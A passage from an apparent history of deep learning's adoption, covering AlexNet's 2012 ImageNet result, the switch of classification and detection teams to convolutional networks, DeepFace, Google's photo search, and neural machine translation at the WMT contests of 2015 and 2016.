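With only three categories and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training compared these probabilities with the correct label and used backpropagation to adjust all the layers together. This was the main difference from the Fisher vector pipeline, in which the early steps were not adjusted in response to the classifier's mistakes.

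The network had 60 million weights but only 1.2 million training photographs, so it could easily have memorised the training set and then done badly on new images. The team's main defence was dropout, which Hinton's group had recently developed. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of units for each example, typically half of those in a layer. No unit can then rely on particular others being present, so each has to learn something useful in many combinations. During testing, all the units are active, and their outputs are scaled down to allow for the larger number. The team used dropout in the fully connected layers, which contained most of the weights.

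Training took about a week on two of Nvidia's consumer GPUs. To speed it up, the team used units that turn negative totals into zero, because the gradient of the older S-shaped units becomes tiny when their totals are large. They also wrote a very efficient GPU program for convolutions, which other teams soon used.

### The result of October 2012

ImageNet released the full results on 13 October 2012. SuperVision's error was 16.4% with the contest's own training data and 15.3% with extra photographs from the wider ImageNet collection. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, had an error of 26.2%. Even without the extra photographs, SuperVision made nearly 10,000 fewer mistakes than ISI on the 100,000 test photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of each score at about half a percentage point at a 99.9% confidence level, so luck cannot explain the gap.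 ImageNet (2013) later found that SuperVision beat ISI in nearly all of the 1,000 categories.

Four of the five other teams had errors between 26.2% and 29.6%, all higher than the 25.8% that won in 2011. The comparison between years is rough because the organisers had changed some of the categories. Xerox and INRIA reported that better training had improved their results on the validation photographs by about 2%, yet their test error was higher than Xerox's in 2011, which suggests that the 2012 categories were harder. The older method was probably still improving slowly.

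### Counting the entrants

Russakovsky and colleagues count 21 teams from 2010 to 2012 combined, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. They write that the "vast majority" of entries in 2013 and almost all teams in 2014 used convolutional networks. Their totals include teams that entered only the object detection task, which began in 2013. The table below covers only classification and is based on their lists of teams and the descriptions the teams gave ImageNet.

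| Year | Teams | Convolutional networks only | Networks with older features | No convolutional network | Winning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 21 | 17 | 3 | 1 | 6.7% |

All the winning error rates are for systems trained on the provided data. A team counts as mixed if its best entry combined a convolutional network with hand-designed features or Fisher vectors. One weak entry in 2010 used a neural network to shorten its list of features but classified the photographs by another method, so it counts as having no convolutional network.

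The table's labels for a few of the 2014 teams are uncertain. The University of Amsterdam and the French telecoms company Orange described their entries too briefly to identify the method, but both had used convolutional networks in 2013 and are listed on the assumption that they did so again. The only team listed without a network, from the University of Isfahan, gave no description. The organisers' list cites only a 2009 paper for it, and its error was 99.5%, the same as random guessing. The table leaves out three teams that used outside training data for all their classification entries. At least two of those teams used convolutional networks.

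Three pairs of teams in the 2013 contest shared members. Matthew Zeiler of New York University worked on both the winning entry, from his company Clarifai, and another entry with his colleague Rob Fergus. One of the other pairs was connected with Orange and the other with Microsoft Research. Counting each pair as one group barely changes the proportion that used convolutional networks, from 16 of 18 teams to 13 of 15 groups.

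### Converts and newcomers

Most of the shift to convolutional networks in 2013 came from new entrants. Of the 16 classification teams that used them, 13 had not taken part before. A method can take over a contest without any earlier team switching to it, if new teams bring it and the others leave.

The other three had predecessors that used older methods. Amsterdam switched entirely to convolutional networks. Oxford combined a convolutional network with a new, layered version of its Fisher vectors, then dropped the Fisher vectors in 2014. IBM, whose 2013 team shared no members with its 2010 team, averaged the outputs of networks and support vector machines. The Tokyo group that came second in 2012 kept its Fisher vectors in 2013, with an error of 24.4%, and combined them with a convolutional network in 2014.

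The 21 team entries from 2010 to 2012 came from 15 teams, counting the two that involved Xerox in 2012 separately. SuperVision already used a neural network and did not return. Of the other 14, four later entered classification with a network, NEC returned only for the detection task, and nine did not return to the main contest after 2012. Their absence is weak evidence about neural networks, because only three of the 11 teams from 2010 took part in 2011, before any serious network had entered.

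Some of the newcomers had previously used conventional methods. The National University of Singapore won the 2012 PASCAL contest with such methods, then entered ImageNet in 2013 with a mixture of them and convolutional networks. Fengjun Lv belonged to the NEC team that won ImageNet in 2010 and returned in 2014 under his own name with an average of three convolutional networks. A count by team name therefore misses some researchers who adopted convolutional networks. It also includes some who already used them, such as Yann LeCun's group at New York University, which had worked on them for decades and first entered the contest in 2013.

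### What made copying easy

The contest gave every laboratory the same photographs and the same measure of success, so researchers at Oxford or Xerox could see exactly how far they were behind the Toronto team without relying on that team's own account of its result. The organisers kept the training and test photographs for classification unchanged from 2012 to 2014. Within a few months of the 2012 contest, they also opened a server where anyone could compare a new program with the official entries.

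Teams could also try the method with relatively few resources. In ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013), several teams report training a network on a single GPU for two to ten days. Clarifai's winning design had 65 million weights, and each network took ten days to train. Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone, came fourth among the teams using the provided data. The following year, Nvidia offered contestants free access to its GPUs.

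Krizhevsky shared his convolution program, cuda-convnet. The Singapore team thanked him for sharing the core code, and a Chinese government institute built its entry on the same software. At least eight of the 16 teams with networks described theirs as based on AlexNet or similar to it. A Berkeley team reproduced AlexNet in an open-source program called decaf. The team said the purpose of its entry was to provide an easy-to-use implementation, and it promised to release the trained weights as well.

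Releasing a network's trained weights saves other researchers more work than releasing its code, because they can run photographs through the network, take the numbers from one of its later layers and train only a small classifier on them. This needs neither a week of GPU time nor a million labelled images. By 2014 the contest rules (ImageNet, 2014) allowed classification teams to use features from two such networks, Caffe and OverFeat, if the networks had been trained on the contest's own data. Yangqing Jia of the decaf team had written Caffe, and at least five of that year's 21 classification teams used or cited it. Google's winning team included both Jia and Pierre Sermanet, who had led New York University's work on OverFeat.

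Public code let many teams take part, but the design of the network and the care taken in training it still made a large difference. In 2013, seven of the 16 teams that used networks had higher error rates than AlexNet's 16.4% on the same test photographs. Berkeley's reproduction of AlexNet had an error rate of 19.2%, partly because it used a single network and left out a step that varied the colours of the training images. The Chinese institute trained a smaller network for two days and got 26.2%, the same as Tokyo's Fisher vectors a year earlier.

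Those choices also explain most of the later progress, since the labelled data did not change. Zeiler used pictures of what the units responded to to choose a better design. A single network of his had an error of 12.5%, and averaging the predictions of several lowered it to 11.7%. In 2014 Google's GoogLeNet was deeper and wider than earlier networks, but extra layers kept the computation manageable by shortening the lists of numbers passing through it. Its error of 6.7% was not far from that of the better-trained human volunteer.

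### What remained of Fisher vectors

Fisher vectors kept improving after neural networks overtook them in 2012. In 2013, Singapore's system, which used no neural network, had an error of 22.4%, and Oxford's layered Fisher vectors had 23.1%. Both would have easily beaten Tokyo's system, which came second in 2012, but the best networks had moved further ahead.

Russakovsky and colleagues write that methods based on Fisher vectors performed strongly in every contest from 2010 to 2014. In 2014, this was true only of methods that combined Fisher vectors with neural networks. A Korean team that added Fisher vectors to its networks came tenth of the 21 teams in the table, and Tokyo came nineteenth. Several teams submitted their networks both with and without older methods, which gives an idea of how much those methods helped.

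| Team | Networks only | With older methods added |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2013 | 17.7% | 15.2% |
| Singapore, 2013 | 15.0% | 14.0% |
| IBM, 2013 | 20.8% | 20.7% |
| KAIST and Cldi (Korea), 2014 | 14.8% | 14.4% |
| Singapore and Samsung, 2014 | 10.3% | 9.8% |

Oxford's large gain overstates the benefit of combining Fisher vectors with networks, because Oxford started with only one network. New York University's OverFeat team cut its error from 15.7% to 14.2% by combining the votes of seven networks instead of using one. The Korean system built its Fisher vectors on a network's output, so by then the two methods were no longer really rivals. A laboratory with long experience of Fisher vectors could still use some of that experience in 2013, but had less and less reason to.

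### The research lag

In October 2012, deep learning produced its first competitive result on ImageNet, which was also its first win in the contest. In the next results, published on 14 November 2013, 16 of 18 classification teams used convolutional networks (ImageNet, 2013). The research lag was therefore at most 13 months. It can't be dated more precisely because there was no contest in between.

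The traffic-sign contest that Schmidhuber cites against the 2012 date would give an earlier start. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)* (2011) shows convolutional networks from two groups leading in January 2011, with about 99% of signs correct. Counting from then gives a lag of 34 months. But traffic signs are standardised and designed to be easy to recognise, so success with them was weak evidence about photographs of dogs and restaurants. Most of the object-recognition teams of 2012 evidently did not see it as a reason to switch, since five of the six still entered without a network.

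The change took longer than 13 months among the established groups. Of the five teams that lost to AlexNet in 2012, two had adopted convolutional networks by November 2013 and a third had by August 2014, 22 months after AlexNet's win. The other two never entered again. The 22-month figure is a better comparison than the 13-month one for the roughly two and a half years in speech, because the speech estimate also describes existing laboratories changing their methods, whereas most of the teams using convolutional networks at ImageNet in 2013 were first-time entrants.

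## Object detection, face recognition and photo search

After the 2012 classification result, researchers at the contest's workshop argued about whether convolutional networks would help with the rest of computer vision, according to *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013). The main question was whether the gains would extend to object detection, in which a program has to find every object of certain kinds in a photograph and draw a box around each one.

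### Why detection was harder

A classifier labels a photograph as a whole, while a detector finds each object in it and draws a box around it. The number, position and size of the objects aren't given in advance, so the detector has to consider a huge number of possible boxes. It can miss an object, report one that isn't there, mark the same one twice or put the box in the wrong place.

Organisers of detection contests judge the position of a predicted box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. The ratio usually has to be at least 0.5. If the correct box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 30 pixels too far to the right, they share 7,000 of 13,000 pixels. The ratio is 0.54, so the predicted box passes. At 40 pixels too far, the ratio is 0.43 and the box fails.

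AlexNet's design made this kind of precision difficult. Max-pooling helps a classifier by making it tolerate small shifts, but it discards information that a detector needs. Girshick and colleagues point out that each unit in the upper convolutional layers responded to an area 195 pixels wide, and that neighbouring units were 32 pixels apart.

Detection also had less labelled data than classification. The detection training set in the 2012 PASCAL VOC contest had only 5,717 photographs, against 1.2 million for ImageNet classification. Someone had to check each photograph for every category. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated that, for ImageNet, checking 60,000 photographs for 200 categories one at a time would have taken 80 times as much effort as labelling a single object in each of 150,000 photographs, even before anyone drew boxes around the objects. They saved work by asking general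 questions first, so that nobody had to look for cats in a photograph with no animals.

The most popular detector before neural networks was the deformable part model. It moved a template of the whole object across the photograph, along with templates of its parts, which could shift a little relative to the whole. The templates matched hand-designed counts of edge directions, similar to SIFT. A rival system from the University of Amsterdam used selective search to find regions that might contain an object, then classified only those regions. Girshick and colleagues write that progress on PASCAL VOC was slow from 2010 to 2012, and that the small gains came mostly from combining existing systems.

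### Mean average precision

Detection contests score programs by mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of a program's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. A program gives each box a confidence score, and including boxes with lower scores can raise recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one category.

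Suppose the test photographs contain four dogs and the program returns five boxes for "dog". In order of confidence, the first, second and fourth boxes are correct. Precision is 1/1 when the program finds the first dog, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. It never finds the last dog, which counts as zero:

average precision = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 ≈ 69%

The mAP is the mean of these scores over all categories. Unlike top-5 error, a higher number is better.

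### How R-CNN reused an ImageNet network

Girshick and his colleagues at Berkeley called their detector R-CNN, short for "regions with CNN features". It kept Amsterdam's region proposals but replaced the hand-designed features, and it processes a photograph in four steps:

1. Selective search proposes about 2,000 regions.
2. The program stretches or squashes each region to 227 by 227 pixels, the size the network requires.
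3. A convolutional network of AlexNet's design turns each region into 4,096 numbers.
4. A linear support vector machine for each category scores those numbers, and the program drops any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring box of the same category.

PASCAL VOC had too few photographs to train a network of this size from scratch, so the team first trained it on ImageNet's classification photographs. They then replaced the output layer with one for PASCAL's 20 categories plus "background" and continued training on regions from PASCAL photographs, a stage called fine-tuning. They used a learning rate a tenth as large in this stage to avoid destroying what the network had learned. The first stage was a form of pre-training, but it used labels, unlike the pre-training in early speech networks.

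Results on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC show how much each stage contributed.

| Detector | mAP |
|---|---|
| Deformable part model | 33.7% |
| R-CNN, network trained only on ImageNet | 44.7% |
| The same after fine-tuning on PASCAL | 54.2% |
| With a further step that corrects the boxes | 58.5% |
| The same with Oxford's 16-layer network of 2014 | 66.0% |

When the network had been trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, and only the support vector machines had been trained on PASCAL's data, the system already scored 11 points higher than the part model. What the network had learned about dogs and chairs in one collection was therefore useful in another. Girshick and colleagues also checked whether the network had already seen the test photographs, and found that less than 1% of them were in the ImageNet data.

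The comparison on the 2010 edition is fairer to the older methods because it includes Amsterdam's detector, which used the same region proposals. Its mAP was 35.1%, while R-CNN's was 50.2% without the box correction and 53.7% with it. The best earlier system, which combined a part model with other methods, scored 40.4%. The R-CNN figures come from a revision for a 2014 conference and are substantially better than those in the paper's first release in November 2013.

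R-CNN was slow, taking 13 seconds per photograph on a GPU, or 53 seconds on a CPU, to find the regions and compute their features. But the team released its code, and fine-tuning for ImageNet's detection task took only 13 hours on one GPU, so other laboratories could try it without much time or hardware.

### The detection contest

ImageNet added a detection task with 200 categories in 2013. The table shows each team's best entry and is based on the results and team descriptions ImageNet published that November.

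| Team, 2013 | Main method | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and Euvision | Hand-designed colour descriptors, rescored by a network | 22.6% |
| NEC and Missouri | Hand-designed features plus features from a network | 20.9% |
| New York University (OverFeat) | Convolutional network | 19.4% |
| Toronto | Convolutional network | 11.5% |
| Sun Yat-sen | Deformable part model | 10.5% |
| UCLA (partial entry) | Hand-designed features in a part-based model | 9.8% |
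| National Tsing Hua | Pre-trained network on proposed regions | 6.1% |
| Illinois | Convolutional network | 1.0% |

Seven of the eight teams used a neural network in at least one entry, but only four used one as the main detector, and none of those four came first or second. The winners ran a network on the whole photograph and used its output to adjust the scores of a detector built on older features. Sun Yat-sen University's team added a network to its part model in a second entry, and its mAP fell from 10.5% to 7.5%. Most classification teams were already using networks that same month, so people knew about the method but had not yet worked out how to use it to draw boxes around objects. R-CNN later reached an mAP of 31.4% on the same test photographs.

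By August 2014, at least 12 of the 14 teams ImageNet lists for the contest used convolutional networks. The other two, from Orange and a Chinese government institute, described their methods only briefly, but the parts they described resemble R-CNN. At least five teams built on R-CNN or used its features. The Berkeley group entered R-CNN as a baseline, with an mAP of 34.5%, and six teams beat it. Amsterdam, the previous year's winner, described its new entries simply as "deep learning".

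Two of the 14 teams still used Fisher vectors alongside their networks. One of them, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2014), combined R-CNN's features with Fisher vectors and a deformable part model in *1-HKUST*. They came fourth by number of categories won among teams that used only the provided data, with an mAP of 28.9%.

Google's GoogLeNet team had the highest mAP at 43.9%, nearly twice the 2013 winning score. The team pre-trained its networks on the classification photographs, which counted as outside data. The best system without outside data scored 37.2%. It came from the National University of Singapore and used the R-CNN design.

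The organisers added 60,658 fully labelled training photographs in 2014, so part of the improvement came from extra data rather than better methods. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing the same systems trained on different data.

| Change in training data | System | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 photographs added | Amsterdam, 2013 | 22.6% | 26.3% |
| 2014 photographs added | R-CNN | 31.4% | 34.5% |
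| Classification photographs added | NEC, 2013 | 19.6% | 20.9% |
| Classification photographs added | Amsterdam, 2014 | 32.0% | 35.4% |

The ImageNet challenge's organizers concluded that each addition of training data was worth roughly one to four points of mean average precision (mAP), out of a total rise of 21.3 points, and that better algorithms explained most of the rest. Adding together the largest effect of each kind gives about seven points, or a third of the rise, which still leaves around 14 points for the change of method. With the same 2014 detection data, the Amsterdam team's older system had an mAP of 26.3% and its new network-based one 32.0%, a gain of just under six points in one year.

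Scores continued to rise long after the switch. *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018) gives the winning score in 2017 as 73.1%.

### DeepFace

Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The leading systems of 2013 used tens of thousands of hand-designed measurements for each face. In *DeepFace*, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) replaced these measurements with a nine-layer network developed at Facebook. They trained it for three days to identify the people in 4.4 million Facebook photographs of 4,030 users. To compare two new faces, the program ran both through the network and measured the similarity between their outputs from one of its last layers.

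The standard test, Labeled Faces in the Wild, consisted of 6,000 pairs of celebrity photographs. DeepFace judged 97.35% of pairs correctly, compared with 96.33% for the best earlier system and 97.53% for people. DeepFace made about 28% fewer errors than the earlier system, but the difference in accuracy was only one percentage point, roughly equal to the earlier system's standard error. The evidence from a test on YouTube videos is stronger, because accuracy rose from 79.7% to 91.4%.

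DeepFace also learned from about 44 times as many photographs as the best earlier system, which had used 99,773. When Taigman and colleagues trained the network on only a tenth of their photographs, its error in naming Facebook users rose from 8.7% to 20.7%. A university group with the same idea and GPUs but without Facebook's photographs might therefore have done much worse, so unused data can speed up adoption at the company that owns it without helping anyone else.

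The network replaced only part of the system. Before a face reached the network, another program located 67 points on it, fitted them to an average three-dimensional head and turned the face towards the camera. It found the points using hand-designed features and a relative of the support vector machine. Without any of this alignment, accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell to 87.9%. With full alignment but simple hand-designed features instead of the network, it was 91.4%. As in speech recognition, researchers replaced the component that limited accuracy most and kept others that worked.

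### Google's photo search

Google used deep learning in a public service before most researchers in object detection or face recognition had adopted it. Google (2013) announced on 23 May that users could search their own photos by what was in them. The Next Web (2013) tried it the same day with searches such as "my photos of flowers" and found it worked "pretty well" without tags or captions.

On 12 June, Rosenberg (2013) explained in *Improving Photo Search* how Google had built its photo search. After the ImageNet result, his team trained networks similar to the Toronto team's and found they had twice the average precision of other approaches on Google's own test photographs. Google acquired the rights to the technology and adapted it to run on billions of images. Rosenberg gave no absolute scores, so outsiders could not check the comparison, but Google was confident enough in the result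 to launch the service within months.

The network needed new labels because ImageNet's categories did not match what people search for. The team started with about 2,000 categories from popular labels on Google+ Photos and trained the network on 5,000 images for each. It then kept the 1,100 categories that the network recognised most precisely. Google could launch a useful product while the network was still poor at many things because it could leave out unreliable categories, which ImageNet contestants could not do. The training images came from the web, where a picture of a flower is often a neat close-up, but Rosenberg reports that the network also worked well on untidy personal photographs.

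### How quickly vision switched

These dates suggest that computer vision did not change overnight in October 2012. Eight months later, a Google paper that used deformable part models to detect 100,000 kinds of object won the best paper award at one of the field's main conferences. Google announced that work on 27 June (*2013 blog posts*, 2013), about two weeks after Rosenberg described the neural photo search. Google was using neural networks to label photographs while still publishing research that used the older method to locate objects.

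Semantic segmentation, in which a program assigns a category to every pixel, also changed more slowly than classification. When Girshick and colleagues tried their ImageNet network on PASCAL's 2011 segmentation test, it averaged 47.9% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for the best system with hand-designed features. They called this a likely tie. They had not fine-tuned the network for the task and expected that to help, but a segmentation researcher could reasonably have waited for better evidence then.

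Object detection has the best-documented delay. The Berkeley group released R-CNN in November 2013, and by August 2014 nearly all the contest's entries used neural networks as their main method, a research lag of at most nine months. Measured from AlexNet's win, the switch took up to 22 months, the first 13 of which were spent finding a way to use an existing network for detection. Counting every 2013 entry that used a network at all would put the majority in November 2013, but it would also class the winning entry, which was based on colour descriptors, as a neural system.

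Google launched its photo search just over seven months after AlexNet's result. Rosenberg's figure, "a little over six months", is probably measured from a slightly later date. Google's voice search had taken 22 months from the Bing result, but photo search had two advantages. Google already had software for training large networks, and it could label photographs before anyone searched for them, so the network did not have to respond while a user waited.

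## Machine translation research, 2013 to 2017

In 2013 and 2014, while neural networks were taking over the ImageNet contest, most machine translation researchers still used them only as additions to phrase-based systems, though a few groups had begun to translate with a neural network alone. By 2017 that approach had replaced phrase-based translation in the field's main contest. Unlike the hybrid systems used in speech recognition, it kept almost none of the older system.

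### How phrase-based translation works

A phrase-based system learns from sentences paired with their translations, which often come from parliamentary records. In 2016, WMT, the main annual contest in machine translation, supplied 1.9 million German–English sentence pairs from the European Parliament (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*).

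The sentence pairs do not show which words correspond, so a program first has to estimate this alignment. It uses expectation-maximisation, the procedure speech researchers used to match sound frames to states. At first it treats every pairing of words within a sentence pair as equally likely. Because "Haus" appears with "house" in many sentence pairs while the words around it change, the estimate for that pairing rises, and other pairings for "house" in the same sentences become less likely.

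The program builds a phrase table from the aligned sentences. It collects pairs of word sequences that match as a unit, whether or not they are grammatical phrases, and counts how often each pair occurs. If "kleine Haus" matched "small house" 40 times and "little house" 10 times, the table gives the two translations probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A separate language model learns from text in the target language alone.

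To translate a new sentence, the program builds the output from left to right. At each step it picks a part of the source sentence that it has not yet translated and adds one of the table's translations for it. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so it keeps a limited number of the best partial translations and drops the rest. It ranks them by a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × log P(phrases) + w₂ × log P(word order) + w₃ × reordering cost + …

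The first term comes from the phrase table and the second from the language model. Engineers tuned the weights on sentences with known translations. They could test a new idea by adding another term to the sum, and over the years they added many.

The method has trouble with words that belong together but stand apart. In the German "Ich rufe dich morgen an" ("I'll call you tomorrow"), the verb is "anrufen", split into "rufe" and "an". Unless the table contains the whole phrase from "rufe" to "an", the program may translate "rufe" as "shout" and be left with a stray "an".

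### BLEU and its main weakness

Translation researchers need a quick way to tell whether a change has helped, and most of them use BLEU. It measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation, the reference:

BLEU = length factor × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's single words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. A word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The length factor is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, in which case it is exp(1 − reference length / translation length). Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

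Suppose the reference is "the committee approved the new budget on Monday".

| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee approved the budget on Monday | 7/7 | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 52 |
| the committee rejected the new budget on Monday | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 59 |
| on Monday the panel passed the new budget | 6/8 | 3/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0 |

The translation with the opposite meaning gets the highest score, and a good paraphrase scores zero. Real scores pool the counts from thousands of sentences, so these errors partly cancel out when two similar systems are compared. They cancel out less when the systems are of different kinds. Bojar and colleagues found that rule-based translators got much lower BLEU scores than their ranking by human judges would suggest.

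WMT ranks systems by human judgement. In 2016, people from 33 research groups ranked competing translations of the same sentence, producing 569,287 pairwise comparisons of systems. The judges often disagreed. Their agreement averaged 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so WMT treats systems as tied when their likely ranks overlap.

### From an extra score to a whole translator

Translation researchers first used neural networks much as speech researchers had, adding them to an existing system without changing the rest. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, describes two common uses. A network could score how well a phrase matched its translation, adding one more term to the weighted sum, or it could reorder a list of candidate translations. Both improved on the best existing systems.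 But a network that only reorders a list cannot produce a translation that the phrase-based program did not generate.

In 2013 and 2014 several groups published designs that dropped the phrase table. One group was led by Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet. Most of the designs had an encoder and a decoder. Both were usually recurrent networks, the kind that Google's speech team later adopted.

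The encoder takes in the source sentence one word at a time. Each word is a list of numbers that the network has learned, and after each one the encoder updates another list, its state. The state after the last word serves as a summary of the sentence. From this summary the decoder calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The program picks a word, feeds it back into the decoder and repeats the process until the decoder signals the end of the sentence. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the steps:

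P(translation | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | word 1, source) × …

Training adjusts all the weights to maximize this probability for the human translations in the parallel texts. Because the network has no language model or phrase table, researchers don't have to tune one against the other.

The summary was the weak point because the encoder had to fit a fifty-word sentence into the same fixed length as a five-word one.

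### Attention

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio solved this by keeping a separate list of numbers for every source word and having the decoder combine the lists again for each word it produced. *Montreal Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT’15* (Jean, Firat and colleagues, 2015) describes the version that the Montreal group entered in the contest. One recurrent network runs through the source sentence forwards and another runs backwards, each producing 1,000 numbers per word. The two sets of numbers are joined to form the word's annotation h, which describes the word and its surroundings.

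Before producing each new word, the network compares the decoder's current state s with every annotation:

eⱼ = v · tanh(W s + U hⱼ)

aⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

c = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

The first line gives source word j a relevance score, using weights v, W and U, which the network learns along with its other weights. The second line turns the scores into shares with the softmax function, as in AlexNet's last layer. The third line averages the annotations, weighted by those shares, and the decoder uses this average, c, to choose the next word.

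Suppose the decoder is translating the French phrase "le chat noir" and has just produced "the". In this example, each annotation has only two numbers: (0, 0) for "le", (1, 0) for "chat" and (0, 1) for "noir". If the relevance scores are 0, 1 and 3, the shares are about 4%, 11% and 84%, and c is (0.11, 0.84). That is close to the annotation for "noir", so the decoder produces "black". At the next step the scores might be 0, 3 and 1. Then c is (0.84, 0.11) and the decoder produces "cat". The words come out in English order without a separate reordering rule, and a long sentence has more annotations.

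### Rare words

A decoder calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary at every step, so a large vocabulary makes training slow. Jean and colleagues write that neural systems were commonly limited to 30,000 to 80,000 target words and produced a placeholder for anything else. This was a serious defect in news translation, where unusual names are common. A phrase table, by contrast, could hold any word from its training texts.

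The Montreal group first tried several workarounds. Its English–German system had a vocabulary of 500,000 words in each language but trained on only a small part of it at a time. When translating, the system chose among the 30,000 most common words plus about ten likely translations of each source word, which came from an alignment program like those used in phrase-based translation. If the network still produced a placeholder, the system found the source word with the largest attention share and either looked it up in a dictionary or copied it into the translation.

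A neater solution was to use units smaller than words. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) used byte-pair encoding, an old file-compression method. It starts with single letters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into one symbol.

If a text contains "hand" four times, "land" three times and "ant" twice, the most common pair of adjacent symbols is "a" and "n", which occurs nine times, so the program merges them into "an". It then merges "an" and "d", which occur together seven times, into "and". Two more merges produce "hand" and then "land". The program can now write "bland", which is not in the text, as "b" and "land", provided that the letter b has occurred somewhere. Common words end up as single symbols and rare ones as a few pieces. The Edinburgh team made 89,500 merges for each pair of languages, and the resulting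 vocabulary covered any word made of letters that had already occurred.

### Back-translation

A second advantage of phrase-based systems was that their language models could learn from untranslated text. WMT offered 187 million sentences of German news in 2016, while Edinburgh had 4.2 million German–English sentence pairs. Early neural translators learned only from such pairs.

The Montreal group used a conventional language model to reorder their networks' output. BLEU rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points, but a second measure of translation errors got worse each time. The Edinburgh group instead turned the spare text into sentence pairs. To train a system from Romanian into English, they translated English news into Romanian by machine and added the resulting pairs to the training data. The Romanian was imperfect, but it served only as input, and the English that the network learned to produce had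 been written by people.

Sennrich and colleagues had only 0.6 million sentence pairs for Romanian and added about 2 million made this way. The BLEU scores below are for their Romanian–English system on the contest's test set.

| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Sentence pairs only | 22.7 |
| With dropout | 27.8 |
| With inconsistent accents removed from the Romanian | 29.2 |
| With back-translated news | 33.3 |
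| Four saved versions of the network combined | 33.9 |

Dropout, which AlexNet had used to reduce memorisation, raised scores slightly more than back-translation did. Both methods help when training data is scarce. But even for Czech–English, where the team started with 52 million sentence pairs, back-translation raised the score from 25.3 to 30.1, with most of the gain coming from the first 2.5 million added sentences. It may have helped partly because the added text was recent news, like the test set, while much of the parallel text was not. The method mainly required computing time, as one GPU translated about 200,000 sentences a day.

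### The contest of 2015

*Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015), published that September, reported 68 entries from 24 institutions. The Montreal group's system appears to have been the only purely neural one. WMT (2015) lists 21 papers in which teams described their systems, and only Montreal's has "neural" in its title. Some of the other systems probably used neural networks for rescoring, which the titles do not show. The others included phrase-based, rule-based and hybrid systems, as well as syntax-based ones, which are statistical but use the grammatical structure of sentences.

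Montreal entered five of the ten translation directions. Its BLEU ranks include only systems trained solely on the organisers' data, which WMT calls constrained systems, while its ranks from human evaluation also include commercial and online systems.

| Direction | Rank by BLEU | Rank by human judges |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 1 of 11 | 1–2 of 16 |
| English to Czech | 1 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
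| Czech to English | 3 of 6 | 3–4 of 7 |
| German to English | 6 of 9 | 6–7 of 13 |
| Finnish to English | 7 of 9 | 10 of 14 |

For English to German, the network tied for first place with a syntax-based system from Edinburgh, even though it had been trained only on the previous year's data. It did relatively worse when translating into English, and worst of all from Finnish, for which there were only about 2 million sentence pairs. Given these results, a researcher working on Finnish could reasonably keep using phrase-based systems.

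### The contest of 2016

WMT received 102 entries from 24 institutions in 2016, covering 12 translation directions. Neural systems were still a minority, though an exact count isn't possible from the organisers' list of entrants because it doesn't label them by method. At least four teams entered neural systems: Edinburgh, New York University with Montreal, the company MetaMind, and the European project Abu-MaTran. Other entries combined neural and older methods. For example, Edinburgh and Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań used attention networks to supply extra scores inside a phrase-based system.

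Neural systems were in the minority, but one came first or tied for first in eight of the 12 directions. Edinburgh's neural entries were the best constrained systems, or tied for best, in seven of the eight directions they entered. Sennrich and colleagues report improvements of 4.3 to 11.2 BLEU over baselines that were also neural, so these figures measure the gains from back-translation, dropout and similar additions rather than neural translation's lead over older methods.

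Edinburgh also submitted phrase-based and syntax-based systems, which offer a better comparison because they all used only the organisers' data. The human judges' scores below show relative quality within each translation direction.

| Direction | Neural | Syntax-based | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| English to German | 0.49 | 0.29 | −0.26 |
| Romanian to English | 0.38 | −0.09 | 0.10 |

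Edinburgh was one of the strongest phrase-based laboratories in the world, so a neglected older system is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

The exceptions were Finnish to English, both Turkish directions, and English to Russian. A rule-based system from the company PROMT won English to Russian by a wide margin, scoring 0.79 against 0.30 for the runner-up, although statistical translation had supposedly displaced rule-based methods long before. From Russian to English, the mixed system from Edinburgh and Poznań scored higher than Edinburgh's pure network, much as networks combined with Fisher vectors had outscored networks alone at ImageNet in 2013.

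### The contest of 2017

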